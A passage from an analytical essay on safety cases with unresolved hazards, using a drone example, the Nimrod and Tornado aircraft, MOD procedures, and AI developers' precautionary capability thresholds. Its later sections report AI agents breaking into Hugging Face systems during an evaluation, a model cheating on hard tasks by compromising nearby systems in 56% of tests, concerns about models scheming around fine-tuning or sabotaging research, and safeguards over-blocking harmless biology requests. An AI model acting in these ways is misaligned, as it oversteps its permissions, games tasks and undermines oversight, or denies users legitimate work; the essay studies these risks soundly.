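| Staff update the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The system goes offline within one day after that | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| The three stages follow each other without delay | none needed | 0.8 |

Multiplying the seven figures gives 0.17, which Barrett and colleagues round to 0.2. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts bound is minus 0.5, which they report as zero because a probability cannot be negative.

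They then worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. If all seven parts are equally certain, each needs a confidence of about 99.3% under either formula, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95, and seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. The same arithmetic applies to any seven-part argument, but they also judged that 99.3% would be extremely difficult to reach for any of these claims, given how poorly people understand AI systems. The fragment is also only a small part of the full safety case, and 95% may be too low for a serious hazard.

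The product rule makes the strong assumption that monitoring, revising the safety case and shutting the system down succeed or fail independently, but all three might depend on the same budget and people. If they tend to succeed or fail together, the chance that all three succeed is higher than the product. Barrett and colleagues also list independence as an assumption of the sum-of-doubts bound, but the derivation above doesn't use it.

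Both formulas also assume that the claim needs every one of its parts to hold. That suits a list of hazards, but not a system with backups, where one safeguard can fail without causing harm. Bloomfield and Rushby ask why modern aircraft have such a good safety record when the formulas would give so little confidence in them. They answer that aircraft have a great deal of redundancy and that a flight control system corrects a small error within a few cycles, neither of which the formulas take into account.

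Conjunction also means that adding any claim that is even slightly doubtful lowers the total confidence. With 256 pieces of evidence, each 99% certain, the product rule gives less than 8%. An author who examines a system more thoroughly can therefore get a lower score than one who leaves things out. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to raise the figure by hand when an argument uses many small and well-justified steps, but this brings back the subjective judgement that the formula was meant to limit.

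The probabilities at the bottom also need a source. Barrett and colleagues prompted 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to estimate how likely it was that investigators would confirm each of eight defeaters to the cyber-misuse argument. Over several rounds, the copies received a summary of each other's answers and revised their own. Their estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of the defeaters, and 19% for the eighth, that a model might scheme to get round its fine-tuning. Ten runs of the procedure gave similar figures, so the estimates are repeatable, but they could still be wrong because copies of one model can all make the same mistake.

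The best-known criticism of such formulas is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016). They examined twelve proposals, by Rushby's (2017) count, and found little evidence that any would give trustworthy results when working safety engineers used them. Proposers usually offered an example in which their formula produced a plausible answer, rather than testing it in an experiment or against historical cases. Graydon and Holloway also found that the formulas sometimes gave implausible answers. Barrett and colleagues cite an interview study in which 13 of 19 practitioners also had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

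Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate probabilities only for a case that assessors have already judged sound, and that they use the results to compare arguments, not to decide whether a system is safe. For the fragment above, Barrett and colleagues calculate, again with invented figures, that refuting a doubt about the monitoring would raise confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, whereas refuting a doubt about the shutdown would raise it only to 0.20. Other things being equal, the developer should therefore start with the monitoring.

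But if this reply is right, a probability cannot support a claim that has an open hazard. Strictly, the calculation applies only to a closed case, one with no unsupported claims and no active defeaters. An author can run it earlier to find weak points, but Barrett and colleagues consider a claim's confidence figure meaningless while a defeater to that claim is unresolved. People who want a graded measure for unfinished safety cases would need a better one.

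### Doubts that an author may carry forward

The main objection to the strict view is that every real safety case leaves some doubt. Rushby himself describes the task as exploring potentially infinite possibilities with finite resources, and accepts that nobody can give an absolute guarantee. If every doubt defeats the claim, then nobody may call anything safe, including airliners with excellent records. Since every system would fail this rule, it couldn't help anyone choose between them, and engineers under pressure would soon learn to stop writing their doubts down.

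Assurance 2.0 answers this by allowing some doubts to remain in a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby call a defeater that nobody can eliminate a residual doubt. One of their examples is a system designed to survive two simultaneous faults. Experience suggests that two is enough, but a third fault is always possible. The author may keep such a doubt after assessing its risk (its likelihood multiplied by its worst-case consequences) and explaining why that risk is tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that the author accept the doubt consciously and record the decision.

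They sort these doubts into three levels:

- A significant doubt poses a risk above the threshold for concern. The author may not carry it forward, and has to eliminate or mitigate it.
- A minor doubt is below the threshold by itself, but many like it could exceed the threshold together. An example is a warning from a code-checking tool that a person has reviewed and dismissed, perhaps wrongly. Ten such warnings might be acceptable and a hundred might not.
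- Negligible doubts are below the threshold even when there are many of them, such as a tool's complaints about programming style.

Some doubts can't be residual. If the author suspects that a step in the reasoning is wrong, Bloomfield and Rushby require an investigation, because the consequences could be serious.

Under the rules for passing statuses upwards, an accepted residual doubt counts as false, as if the author had refuted it, so the top-level claim can be true again. This happens even though someone has only judged the risk of a third fault small enough to ignore, without showing that the fault won't happen. Readers have to check the list of residual doubts to see how much of the top-level claim rests on evidence and how much on tolerated risk.

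The decision is also only as reliable as the risk assessment behind it. For now, Bloomfield and Rushby leave both the assessment and the threshold to the best efforts of experts. Barrett and colleagues found no method in Assurance 2.0 for assessing the risk, and they doubt that some AI hazards nobody has yet seen can be assessed.

Even so, the reply answers the objection. Under this form of the strict view, the assessment must be finished, but certainty is not required. Doubts may remain only if somebody has examined them and found them small. A hazard can even qualify with its controls unfinished, if the assessment shows that the risk would be small without them.

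### Whether an unclassified hazard can be minor

A doubt is minor if its likelihood multiplied by its consequences is below the threshold. Nobody has judged the consequences of an unclassified hazard, so this product can't be calculated. Anyone who calls the hazard minor has classified it without doing the assessment. The Nimrod's fire hazard got its "Tolerable" rating in roughly this way.

The author might still be able to support the safety claim by showing that the hazard will arise so rarely that the risk would be below the threshold whatever the consequences. If the drone firm kept all its flights ten kilometres from the hospital, it could assume that a lost link near the helipad would always end in a collision with an air ambulance, and might still conclude that the risk was negligible. But the firm would then have assessed H9 on the assumption of a catastrophic outcome, so the entry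 would no longer be unclassified. The argument also requires good evidence about likelihood, which a team will seldom have if it has not studied the hazard well enough to judge its severity.

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a similar problem with the code-checking tool, where it is very hard to know what harm each wrongly dismissed warning could do. They suggest limiting the likelihood instead, by collecting statistics on how often human reviewers make mistakes. In the worst case, every dismissed warning is a real fault, and together the faults could appear unacceptably often even though each might be rare. They conclude that the developer would then have to act, for instance by using a better tool. The same reasoning counts against accepting a batch of unclassified hazards on the grounds that each one seems unlikely to matter.

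An unquantified hazard has a better chance of being accepted than an unclassified one. Bloomfield and Rushby ask only for good reason to think that the risk is well below the threshold, not for an exact figure. If the severity is known and the experts can defend an upper limit on the likelihood, they may be able to accept the doubt without agreeing on a number.

### The strict verdict on the drone

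The manager cannot sign the form stating that the drone is "safe to fly". The subclaim for H8 is unsupported because the firm has not tested its fix. The firm also can't treat a catastrophic hazard as a residual doubt without good evidence that battery fires are very rare. The subclaim for H9 is unsupported because nobody has assessed the hazard, so the firm can't call it minor. H10 is the closest to acceptable, since the firm knows its severity and has controls in place. If the firm's experts could show that the remaining risk was well below the threshold, they could record the missing figure as a residual doubt. But they can't agree whether the assessment is finished, so this defeater is also still active.

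Any one of the three would leave the top-level claim unsupported. Even if the firm tested its batteries and settled the argument about the vision software, the manager could not sign until somebody had analysed the lost radio link.

She would not have to declare the drone unsafe either. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an assessor finish with a "sentencing statement", which gives a judgement on the system and the reasons for it. Their draft wording lets the assessor judge the system "adequately safe" or "unsafe", or say that "the case is insufficient to make a judgment". On the strict view, the drone's safety case currently deserves the third judgement.

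## The view that a limited claim can stand if open hazards are declared and accepted

When an assessor finds a safety case insufficient for a judgement, somebody still has to decide whether to use the system in the meantime. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, whose advice Haddon-Cave drew on for his "Risk Case", approach safety cases with that decision in mind, so they would have an author argue that the risks are controlled and say where work remains, instead of declaring the system safe.

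Proponents of this view want safety cases to help people decide whether to accept a risk and where to spend money on reducing it. They also want better ways to get risk information to senior management. A report that concludes only that an aircraft is safe gives a senior officer nothing to decide. If the report lists an unassessed fire hazard beside a hot pipe, she can ground the aircraft, restrict how crews fly it, pay for the analysis, or accept the risk in her own name.

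People who hold this view can agree with the strict view that an open hazard defeats an unrestricted claim of safety. But they would then rewrite the claim so that it no longer covers the hazard, or names it as an exception, and let the new claim stand. Assurance 2.0 also lets an author carry some doubts forward, but only after assessing them, whereas a limited claim can go ahead with the assessment unfinished.

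The claim has to state its exceptions. "The risks are controlled" is as false as "the system is safe" if one of the risks is uncontrolled.

### Operating limits, caveats and acceptance

An operating limit restricts how people use a system, so that a hazard cannot arise or cannot do much harm. Every safety case has limits, because it covers only a given use and environment. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, these limits matter more for air forces than for airlines, because airliners fly in a stable and well-understood setting, while military aircraft do varied and sometimes inherently dangerous work.

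An operating limit is the most secure way to narrow a claim, because the argument inside the limit can be complete. If the survey drone never flies where it could reach the hospital, hazard H9 (the lost radio link near the helipad) cannot arise, and the narrower claim does not depend on the missing analysis. Even an assessor who follows Bloomfield and Rushby's rules could accept such a claim.

An operating limit protects people only if the operators know about it and obey it. The Nimrod's safety case in effect assumed a limit on using the cross-feed duct in flight, but crews routinely exceeded it.

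A caveat is a condition attached to a safety claim because part of the argument is unfinished. A good caveat identifies the hazard, the missing work, the person responsible for that work, and the date when permission to operate lapses. The phrase "further work" in the Nimrod log included none of these details. A caveat for the drone's battery might prohibit flights over people until the new design passes its fire test, make the chief engineer responsible for the test, and ground the drone on 31 March if she has not reported.

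Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by an authorized, named person to operate despite a stated remaining risk. It makes clear who will answer for the consequences, but it doesn't reduce the risk or add evidence. It can therefore justify a decision to fly but not a claim that the drone is safe.

### How the MOD handles caveats

The MOD's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) is a procedure for the teams that buy and support British military equipment. It accepts that a project may have to pass a key milestone with some of its safety information incomplete. If people will be exposed to the equipment, as they are in trials, training and service, the "delegated authority" has to consider how to deal with the shortfall. This is the person to whom the ministry has formally delegated responsibility for the project's safety. Before going ahead with caveats, she should consider:

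- how to tell the people who need to know about them;
- how to enforce them;
- whether they introduce new hazards or make known ones worse;
- whether several caveats might interact in a way that degrades safety.

The drone shows why the last two questions matter, because restrictions that are each sensible by themselves can increase exposure to other hazards. To reduce the harm from a battery fire, the firm might forbid flights over crowded streets. In a small town, the quieter route could run past the hospital, where nobody has worked out what happens if the radio link fails. The firm might also tell its pilots to fly lower so that a falling drone does less damage, but the vision software would have more chances to make a mistake because there are more obstacles near the ground.

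The MOD also warns teams not to rush caveats through because of pressure to reach a milestone. It gives much less advice on removing them. The section of the procedure headed "Safety Case Caveats and their Removal" does not discuss removal. The MOD asks teams to plan removal carefully, using reviews and the normal approvals process, in one sentence under a later heading, "Extent of the Safety Case". The procedure does not require caveats to have an expiry date.

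A companion procedure, the MOD's *Hazard Log* (2022), makes unfinished work harder to overlook. A team should assign each agreed control to an owner, such as the main contractor for a design change or the training authority for a new topic in maintenance training. Reports from the log must distinguish controls in place from those that are only planned, and the project's safety committee should regularly review whatever is outstanding. However, the equipment does not automatically go out of use if an owner is late.

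The safety case report, which is the document people sign, is partly a progress report. Defence Standard 00-056, the MOD's standard for safety management, defines it as a summary of the argument and evidence that also "documents progress against the Safety Programme". The MOD's template for the report has a place for unfinished risk-reduction work and the organisation responsible, safety requirements the system is unlikely to meet, evidence against the safety case, and any limits operators must observe.

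The claim also changes as a project advances. According to the MOD's *Safety Cases During the Project Life Cycle* (2011), a report for the first business case has to show only that the team understands the potential risks and has a strategy for controlling them. Before a trial, the report has to show that the team can run it with an adequate and known level of safety. When the equipment enters service, the claim is that the complete system is safe to use "within defined limits". A hazard that is acceptably open at the first business case may therefore be a reason not to put the equipment into service.

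### Who may accept a risk

The MOD distinguishes three meanings of a signature on a safety case report. Someone who "agrees" the report confirms that it fairly represents the current situation, as far as she knows. Someone who "endorses" it asserts that it meets policy and good practice. Someone who "authorises" it accepts responsibility. An adviser who has not read the report, as QinetiQ had not in the Nimrod case, cannot honestly even agree it.

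The decision-maker depends on what the team has found:

| What the team finds | Who decides | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|
| Safety information is incomplete at a milestone | The delegated authority | Any caveats or limits on use |
| The team has not reduced a risk to ALARP | The project safety committee agrees who must act | An uncompleted action, for correction in the next phase |
| A risk is still "Unacceptable" after every practicable reduction | Leaders at two-star level (a major general or equivalent), with the equipment's user and the duty holder | A written agreement on when the exposure is acceptable and why |
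| The system as a whole is not safe enough | The duty holder | A report that identifies the shortfall and plainly states this conclusion |

The last row may be the most useful part of the procedure. The MOD calls it "a valid outcome" for a safety case to conclude that a system is not safe enough, and leaves the duty holder to decide whether to use the system anyway. A commander who urgently needs an aircraft does not have to persuade her engineers to call it safe. They can report what they know, and she can decide to fly it and answer for that decision. This removes one motive for marking hazards as closed without resolving them, as the Nimrod team did with hazard H73.

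Regulatory Article 1205 requires a safety case for each type of military aircraft and its supporting systems. Once the aircraft is in service with the armed forces, the operating duty holder, the middle of three levels of duty holder, owns the safety case. The duty holders must ensure that the risks to life are both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). According to the Military Aviation Authority, a good safety case lets operators accept additional risk for an operational gain, because they understand the baseline they are departing from. They can understand the baseline only if somebody has assessed it, and nobody had properly assessed the Nimrod's fire hazard.

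The American rules are more explicit about rank. MIL-STD-882E sorts risks into high, serious, medium and low, and requires the appropriate authority to accept them before people are exposed to the hazard. Under Pentagon acquisition policy, a programme manager can accept medium and low risks. Serious risks go to the programme executive officer, and high risks to the service's senior acquisition executive. A representative of the equipment's users must also formally concur before a serious or high risk is accepted. The programme manager, who is under the most direct pressure to deliver on time, therefore cannot accept the worst risks alone.

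British procedures also give some bodies a veto. The MOD's archived *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2007) calls this a "red card" and uses the term "safety regulator" only for a body that has one. In the 2011 table, the authority that releases equipment into service has a red card, but the panel that reviews the safety of ordnance can only withhold its endorsement, which does not stop the equipment from entering service. Nobody outside the project has a red card at the two business-case stages. The MOD adds that the project remains responsible for safety even when it follows an adviser's or regulator's requirements.

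### The Tornado's list of unfinished work

The Tornado was a combat aircraft that Britain developed with Germany and Italy. The RAF's project team issued its first safety case report in March 2004, and the air commodore who led the team approved it that July. The team was much more open about what it had not finished than BAE Systems was when presenting its work on the Nimrod that same year.

The top-level claim in the *Tornado Safety Case Report* is that "MoD operations of the Tornado operational weapon system are acceptably safe". The claim covers RAF flying in peacetime conditions, within the aircraft's official release to service. It does not yet cover flying by contractors or operations with hazards beyond those of peacetime, which is a large exclusion for a combat aircraft.

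The Tornado integrated project team's *Summary of ongoing developmental areas* (2004), an annex, lists 92 pieces of unfinished work. Half belong to the safety case for the whole aircraft, and half to a second safety case for the document that sets out the conditions in which the aircraft may fly. Every item cites a numbered goal in the GSN diagrams, so a reader can find the incomplete part of the argument.

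Some of the items are minor. The team had to confirm that a particular leaflet was relevant, and to define the RAF's human resources and welfare systems. Others are fundamental, including a system for managing hazards, arrangements for an independent safety audit, and a justification that "hazards are identified and communicated". The annex gives them all the same brief treatment, so a busy officer could easily miss the lack of audit arrangements among the minor items. Haddon-Cave later criticised military safety cases in general for giving minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.

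The team had also not yet defined its safety targets, so it had no settled standard for the word "acceptably" in its main claim. It used an interim limit of two aircraft lost to technical causes per 100,000 flying hours. Its hazard log was also unfinished. Most of the 92 items record missing documents, definitions or justifications rather than particular hazards, so nobody could have used the list to count the Tornado's open hazards or find the worst of them.

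The annex does not give any item an owner or a date. It makes the whole list part of the team's safety programme plan, which the Tornado safety manager controlled.

Despite these gaps, the *Tornado Safety Case Report* concludes that there is "a valid safety case" for continuing to operate the aircraft. It finds no fundamental weakness in how the project managed safety. It considers the main problems to be undocumented practices and poor coordination between organisations, which were already being corrected. The report also relies on more than 1.2 million flying hours by the RAF and another 1.1 million by the partner nations.

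That record is good evidence about the overall loss rate. At the interim limit, about 46 Tornados would have been lost to technical causes over the combined 2.3 million hours, enough to give a fair estimate of the rate. The record is weaker evidence about the future, as was the Nimrod's long service record. The RAF needed to fly the Tornado beyond its original design life of 4,000 hours, and the report lists "obsolescence and life extension" among the areas still in development.

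The Tornado team met half of McDermid and Kelly's standard by declaring where work remained, but it did not use most of those gaps to narrow the claim. The annex contains no flying restrictions based on unfinished items and no record of who accepted the risk in the meantime. In a fuller version of this approach, the team would have identified the few items that could hide a serious hazard and set an operating limit or obtained a signed risk acceptance for each.

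### When acceptance becomes routine

Haddon-Cave relates that Kelly himself warned against the "Apologetic Safety Case", in which developers argue that something "doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...". They do this to avoid a redesign that they cannot afford or do not want to admit is necessary. Someone determined to keep a project on schedule could misuse a limited claim in the same way, by attaching a caveat to every open hazard.

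Caveats can also come to seem harmless over time. Fuel leaks on the Nimrod in the 1970s and 1980s "did not ring alarm bells", and Haddon-Cave calls this the normalisation of deviance. Each safe flight seems to confirm that the caveat doesn't matter, even when the hazard is so rare that thousands of safe flights would be expected anyway.

Defenders of the view can reply that acceptance should become harder as the risk grows, and the British procedures are meant to achieve this. If specialists keep raising a safety concern and the project keeps discounting it, the MOD requires someone outside the immediate decision to endorse the project's reasons, and escalates the dispute where appropriate. Senior managers and commanding officers should also be told when a project can't mitigate a serious hazard.

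A rule that sends only "Unacceptable" risks to two-star level gives a team a reason to avoid that label. The Nimrod team classed H73, a fire risk, as "Tolerable", so it never had to ask a senior officer to accept it. The people who classify a risk therefore need at least as much scrutiny as the people who accept it.

A different worry is that caveats will outlast the work meant to remove them. An expiry date helps if permission to operate ends on that date, but a team can ignore one that only triggers a reminder. Even a real deadline can become a formality when the same manager renews it every six months, so each renewal should require a new explanation and a more senior signature than the last.

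Figures on how many caveats teams clear on time would help to show how often caveats last too long. The MOD's procedure does not require these figures, but teams responsible for large and complex systems must use a "maturity tool" to look for gaps in their safety case reports and submit the results to a central dashboard. If the ministry added the age of each caveat and the number of renewals, it could see which projects were relying on permanent exceptions. Without such figures, it is reasonable to suspect that some caveats last too long, but there is no good basis for estimating how many.

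### Accepting a risk of unknown size

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can accept a risk without knowing roughly how big it is. An officer who signed for the Nimrod's hazard H73 while it was unclassified would not have known whether she was accepting a scorched panel or the loss of the aircraft and everyone in it.

The objection is also practical, because under both the British and American rules the size of a risk determines who may accept it. An unclassified hazard has no risk level, so the rules do not assign it to anyone. It is likely to stay with the project team, as the Nimrod's H73 did, although that team may be the least suitable group to handle it.

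An operating limit can sometimes avoid the problem by preventing the hazard from arising, so that nobody has to accept it. The organisation could also place the hazard in the worst class until somebody assesses it, which would send it to the most senior authority.

If neither is possible, there may still be a good reason to go ahead. Suppose a commander has one aircraft to evacuate people who will probably be killed if they stay where they are. She could reasonably use it with an unassessed fire hazard, because she knows enough about the danger of leaving them there. It would be sensible to record that nobody knows the size of the risk, explain why waiting would be worse, and limit the permission to that evacuation.

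Her decision would be defensible, but the claim that "the risks are controlled" would still be false. The objection therefore defeats a safety claim that covers an unclassified hazard, but it does not rule out every decision to operate without such a claim. An organisation that separates the decision to operate from the safety claim can act in an emergency without putting a false claim in its safety case. It also has to be honest about what counts as an emergency, since a late delivery can feel like one to the people responsible for it.

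### The limited verdict on the drone

The manager cannot sign a form stating that the drone is "safe to fly" over the town. Nobody knows what the drone would do if it lost its radio link near the helipad, so nobody at the firm can accept that risk. The firm also has no equivalent of military necessity, since it would only lose some business by waiting for the analysis.

She might be able to sign a narrower statement for flights over open farmland, if it dealt with each open hazard separately.

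For H8, the battery fire, the limit would ban flights over or near people until the new design passes its test. The firm would then have to check whether the limit creates a new hazard. A burning drone could set fire to a dry field, so the statement should also rule out flights over ripe crops.

For H9, the limit would be a minimum distance from the hospital, large enough to allow for a drone that keeps flying after the link fails. If the drone can fly for another 12 minutes at 10 metres per second, it could travel 7.2 kilometres in still air. A two-kilometre exclusion zone would therefore be too small, but ten kilometres would leave some margin for wind.

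H10, the vision software error, could still happen over farmland, so an operating limit can reduce the harm but not exclude the hazard. The firm knows the severity and has controls in place, so a director has something definite to accept if she thinks the assessment is good enough without a likelihood figure. She should record her reasons and set a date to review them.

Her acceptance would deserve less weight than a duty holder's. The firm profits from the flights, and the farm workers and walkers below have not agreed to the risk. An aviation regulator with the power to refuse should therefore see the statement, including all three open hazards, before the first flight.

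The farmland flights would also let the firm collect data on how often the vision software goes wrong. They would not be grounds for lifting the restriction around the hospital, because that depends on an analysis of the lost link. If the work is unfinished when the caveats expire, the drone also has to stop flying over the farmland, unless someone with the authority to renew the caveats can explain why the delay is acceptable.

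## The view that an unclassified hazard should be given the worst credible class

Nobody can knowingly accept a risk of unknown size, but an organisation can decide how to treat the hazard while it assesses the risk. Precautionary classification means placing an unclassified hazard in the most severe class the organisation has not ruled out, and applying the safeguards that class requires. The drone firm would treat the lost radio link near the helipad (H9) as catastrophic from the day someone logged it. It could move H9 to a lower class only after an analysis showed that losing the link would cause less than catastrophic harm.

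People who hold this view worry that an organisation will treat an unclassified hazard much like a minor one, because nobody has instructions to act on a blank entry, even though the hazard could belong to any class. The Nimrod, for example, went on flying with a blank beside its fire hazard. The drone firm decides when to do the analysis and earns money from flying in the meantime, while the patients in the air ambulance have no say, so the rule is meant to make the firm bear the consequences of not knowing.

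A simple calculation shows when the safeguards are worth the money. Let p be the chance that a lost link causes a collision during the drone's working life, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of safeguards that would prevent it. The safeguards are worth buying if

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

If the safeguards cost £20,000 and a collision would do £20m of harm, the break-even probability is one in a thousand. To justify leaving the safeguards out, the firm would need good grounds for thinking that p is below that, and a firm that has not studied the hazard has no such grounds. The ALARP test, with its allowance for gross disproportion, would lower the threshold further. But the argument weakens as the safeguards become more expensive. If the only effective one were to keep the drone on the ground, at a cost of £2m in lost business, the break-even probability would rise to one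 in ten.

### Credible and conceivable outcomes

Safety engineers often ask for the worst credible outcome, meaning the worst that a plausible chain of events could produce, given what the team knows about the system and its surroundings. Asking for the worst imaginable outcome would make the rule useless, because people can imagine a catastrophe from almost anything. A drone that loses its link could conceivably fall on the hospital's oxygen store and burn the building down. For H9, the worst credible outcome is a collision with an air ambulance, because the drone might drift, helicopters use the helipad, and nobody has shown that the two can't collide.

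"Credible" has no exact boundary, so a team that wants to avoid a severe class can call the severe outcome incredible. The team should have to record a justification for this, as it would for closing an entry in the MOD's hazard log. The justification should show that the team looked for a way the accident could happen and found something that prevents it, not just that nobody has thought of a way.

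A severe class also determines only how strong the safeguards must be, not which ones to use. If the firm fears that the drone will drift, it might program the drone to hold its position when the link fails. That would increase the danger if the drone were in a helicopter's approach path. Even with a precautionary class, the firm therefore needs some understanding of the hazard to choose safeguards.

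### Claude Opus 4

The AI company Anthropic has a version of this rule in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy uses capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that the company has said require stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, a model needed these safeguards if it had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below one. The safeguards were grouped into AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic had released every earlier model under the second, ASL-2.

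In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards before determining whether the model needed them. It was concerned that Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the safeguards, but it could not yet conclude the same about Opus 4. Anthropic called the decision proactive, although as it described its own rule, the safeguards were required if the determination was unfinished.

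ASL-3 included classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways round the classifiers. To stop thieves from copying the model, it introduced more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access and limiting how fast data could leave its secure systems. It reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. The full report, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), adds that the company began work on the protections in anticipation of future models, which gave it time to build them before it was sure it needed them.

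Later testing did not settle the matter. Nine months after the release, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it had supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

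### From ChatGPT agent to Astra

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a High threshold and a more severe Critical one. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had prepared for this in June by strengthening safeguards, expanding testing and adding security controls. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. Its cyber safeguards combine refusal training, classifiers and later detection of misuse.

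Astra is the most informative case because OpenAI reached a firm conclusion. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI had strong preliminary results and expert assessments, but was still testing the model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored its reasoning for risky actions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also planned to slow development until the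 safeguards its framework required were in place.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical classification. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

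If OpenAI had waited for these results, it would have worked on Astra for another 25 days under weaker controls. This is the best evidence for the rule, but it is only one case, and the precautionary classification was not the only reason for the stronger controls. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both that incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards.

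Other developers face the same uncertainty. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Google's safety assessment of the model could not rule out various thresholds. In November 2026, Techkoll's AI-written article *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its RSP, but this second-hand account is too weak as evidence to count as another example of the rule being applied.

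### Who decides that a class has been ruled out

The rule depends on an honest judgment of whether the severe class is still possible, and the developer usually makes that judgment about its own product. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, similar to the one its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. This is a sensible compromise when the precaution is a document, because the company can do the extra work without settling the classification.

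Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its AI research threshold. A developer that defines its own classes can also change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers revised thresholds for both AI research and new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic said it revised the weapons threshold to track the threat more closely. That may well be right, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a revised threshold is more accurate or just more convenient for the developer. An independent assessor should therefore approve both the decision to rule out a class and any change to its definition.

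### A log full of severe hazards

A severe label is less useful when a team has to give it to a large share of the hazards in its log, as the Nimrod team might have had to. Something similar may be happening in AI. In July 2026 OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 with different prices and abilities, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three, including the cheapest, as High in both cybersecurity and biology.

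A defender of this view can reply that the same label may be right for three capable models. The scheme still distinguished between dangers, since none of the three reached High in AI self-improvement, and OpenAI adapted the safeguards to what each model could do. For the Nimrod, the practical remedy would have been to look first at the hazards that could obviously lead to disaster, such as fuel near a hot pipe.

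However, these precautions burden users as well as the developer. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions, and the widely available one, Claude Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and hands them to an older model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A biologist with a harmless question gets a weaker answer because the company can't be sure that other users' intentions are harmless. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer cybersecurity and biology requests than the previous version, and Anthropic claims that the safeguards are just as robust. If that is correct, many of the earlier blocks inconvenienced users without protecting anyone.

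In the calculation at the start of this section, C should therefore include the burden on users. Developers can reduce this burden by giving vetted users fuller access, as Anthropic does through its verification programmes for security and life-science organisations. They should also keep measuring how much legitimate work their safeguards block. Otherwise a company could easily show caution by placing the burden on its customers.

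### The incentive to finish the assessment

Once the safeguards are in place, a developer may see little reason to complete the analysis, since it can already operate and the analysis might show that the hazard is worse than it assumed. Supporters of the rule answer that expensive safeguards give the developer a reason to finish, because a reassuring result would allow it to remove them. That should motivate the drone firm, which wants the business near the hospital, but it is less likely to motivate a developer that can easily afford the safeguards, and Anthropic found that it could implement ASL-3 at reasonable cost.

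OpenAI confirmed Astra's class within a month, while Anthropic's question about biology stayed open. Slow science seems a better explanation for the delay than reluctance, since Anthropic did seek more evidence and the models changed faster than the studies could finish. Anthropic also had a reason to want a definite answer, because it had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and competitors to act, and it found that its case was weak while it was uncertain itself.

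A precautionary class should still have an owner and an expiry date, and each renewal should meet the same tougher conditions as the renewal of a caveat. Otherwise, "we are treating it as severe" can become as permanent and uninformative as "further work" was in the Nimrod log.

### Hazards that fit no class

Most engineering severity scales measure harm to people or equipment, so they can accommodate almost any hazard. If gulls start attacking a firm's drone, the firm can rate the attacks on the same scale as a battery fire. AI capability thresholds, however, are usually tied to particular dangers, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, so there is no worst class to assign to a danger that has no threshold.

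The Hugging Face incident illustrates a related gap in the Critical threshold, which measures how capable a model is of attacking well-defended systems but not how likely it is to attack something without permission. The agents that broke in came from models below that threshold, since Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated Critical. A less capable model can still cause serious harm if it has a strong tendency to attack without permission. OpenAI later tested this tendency by giving models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by compromising nearby systems. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra in none.

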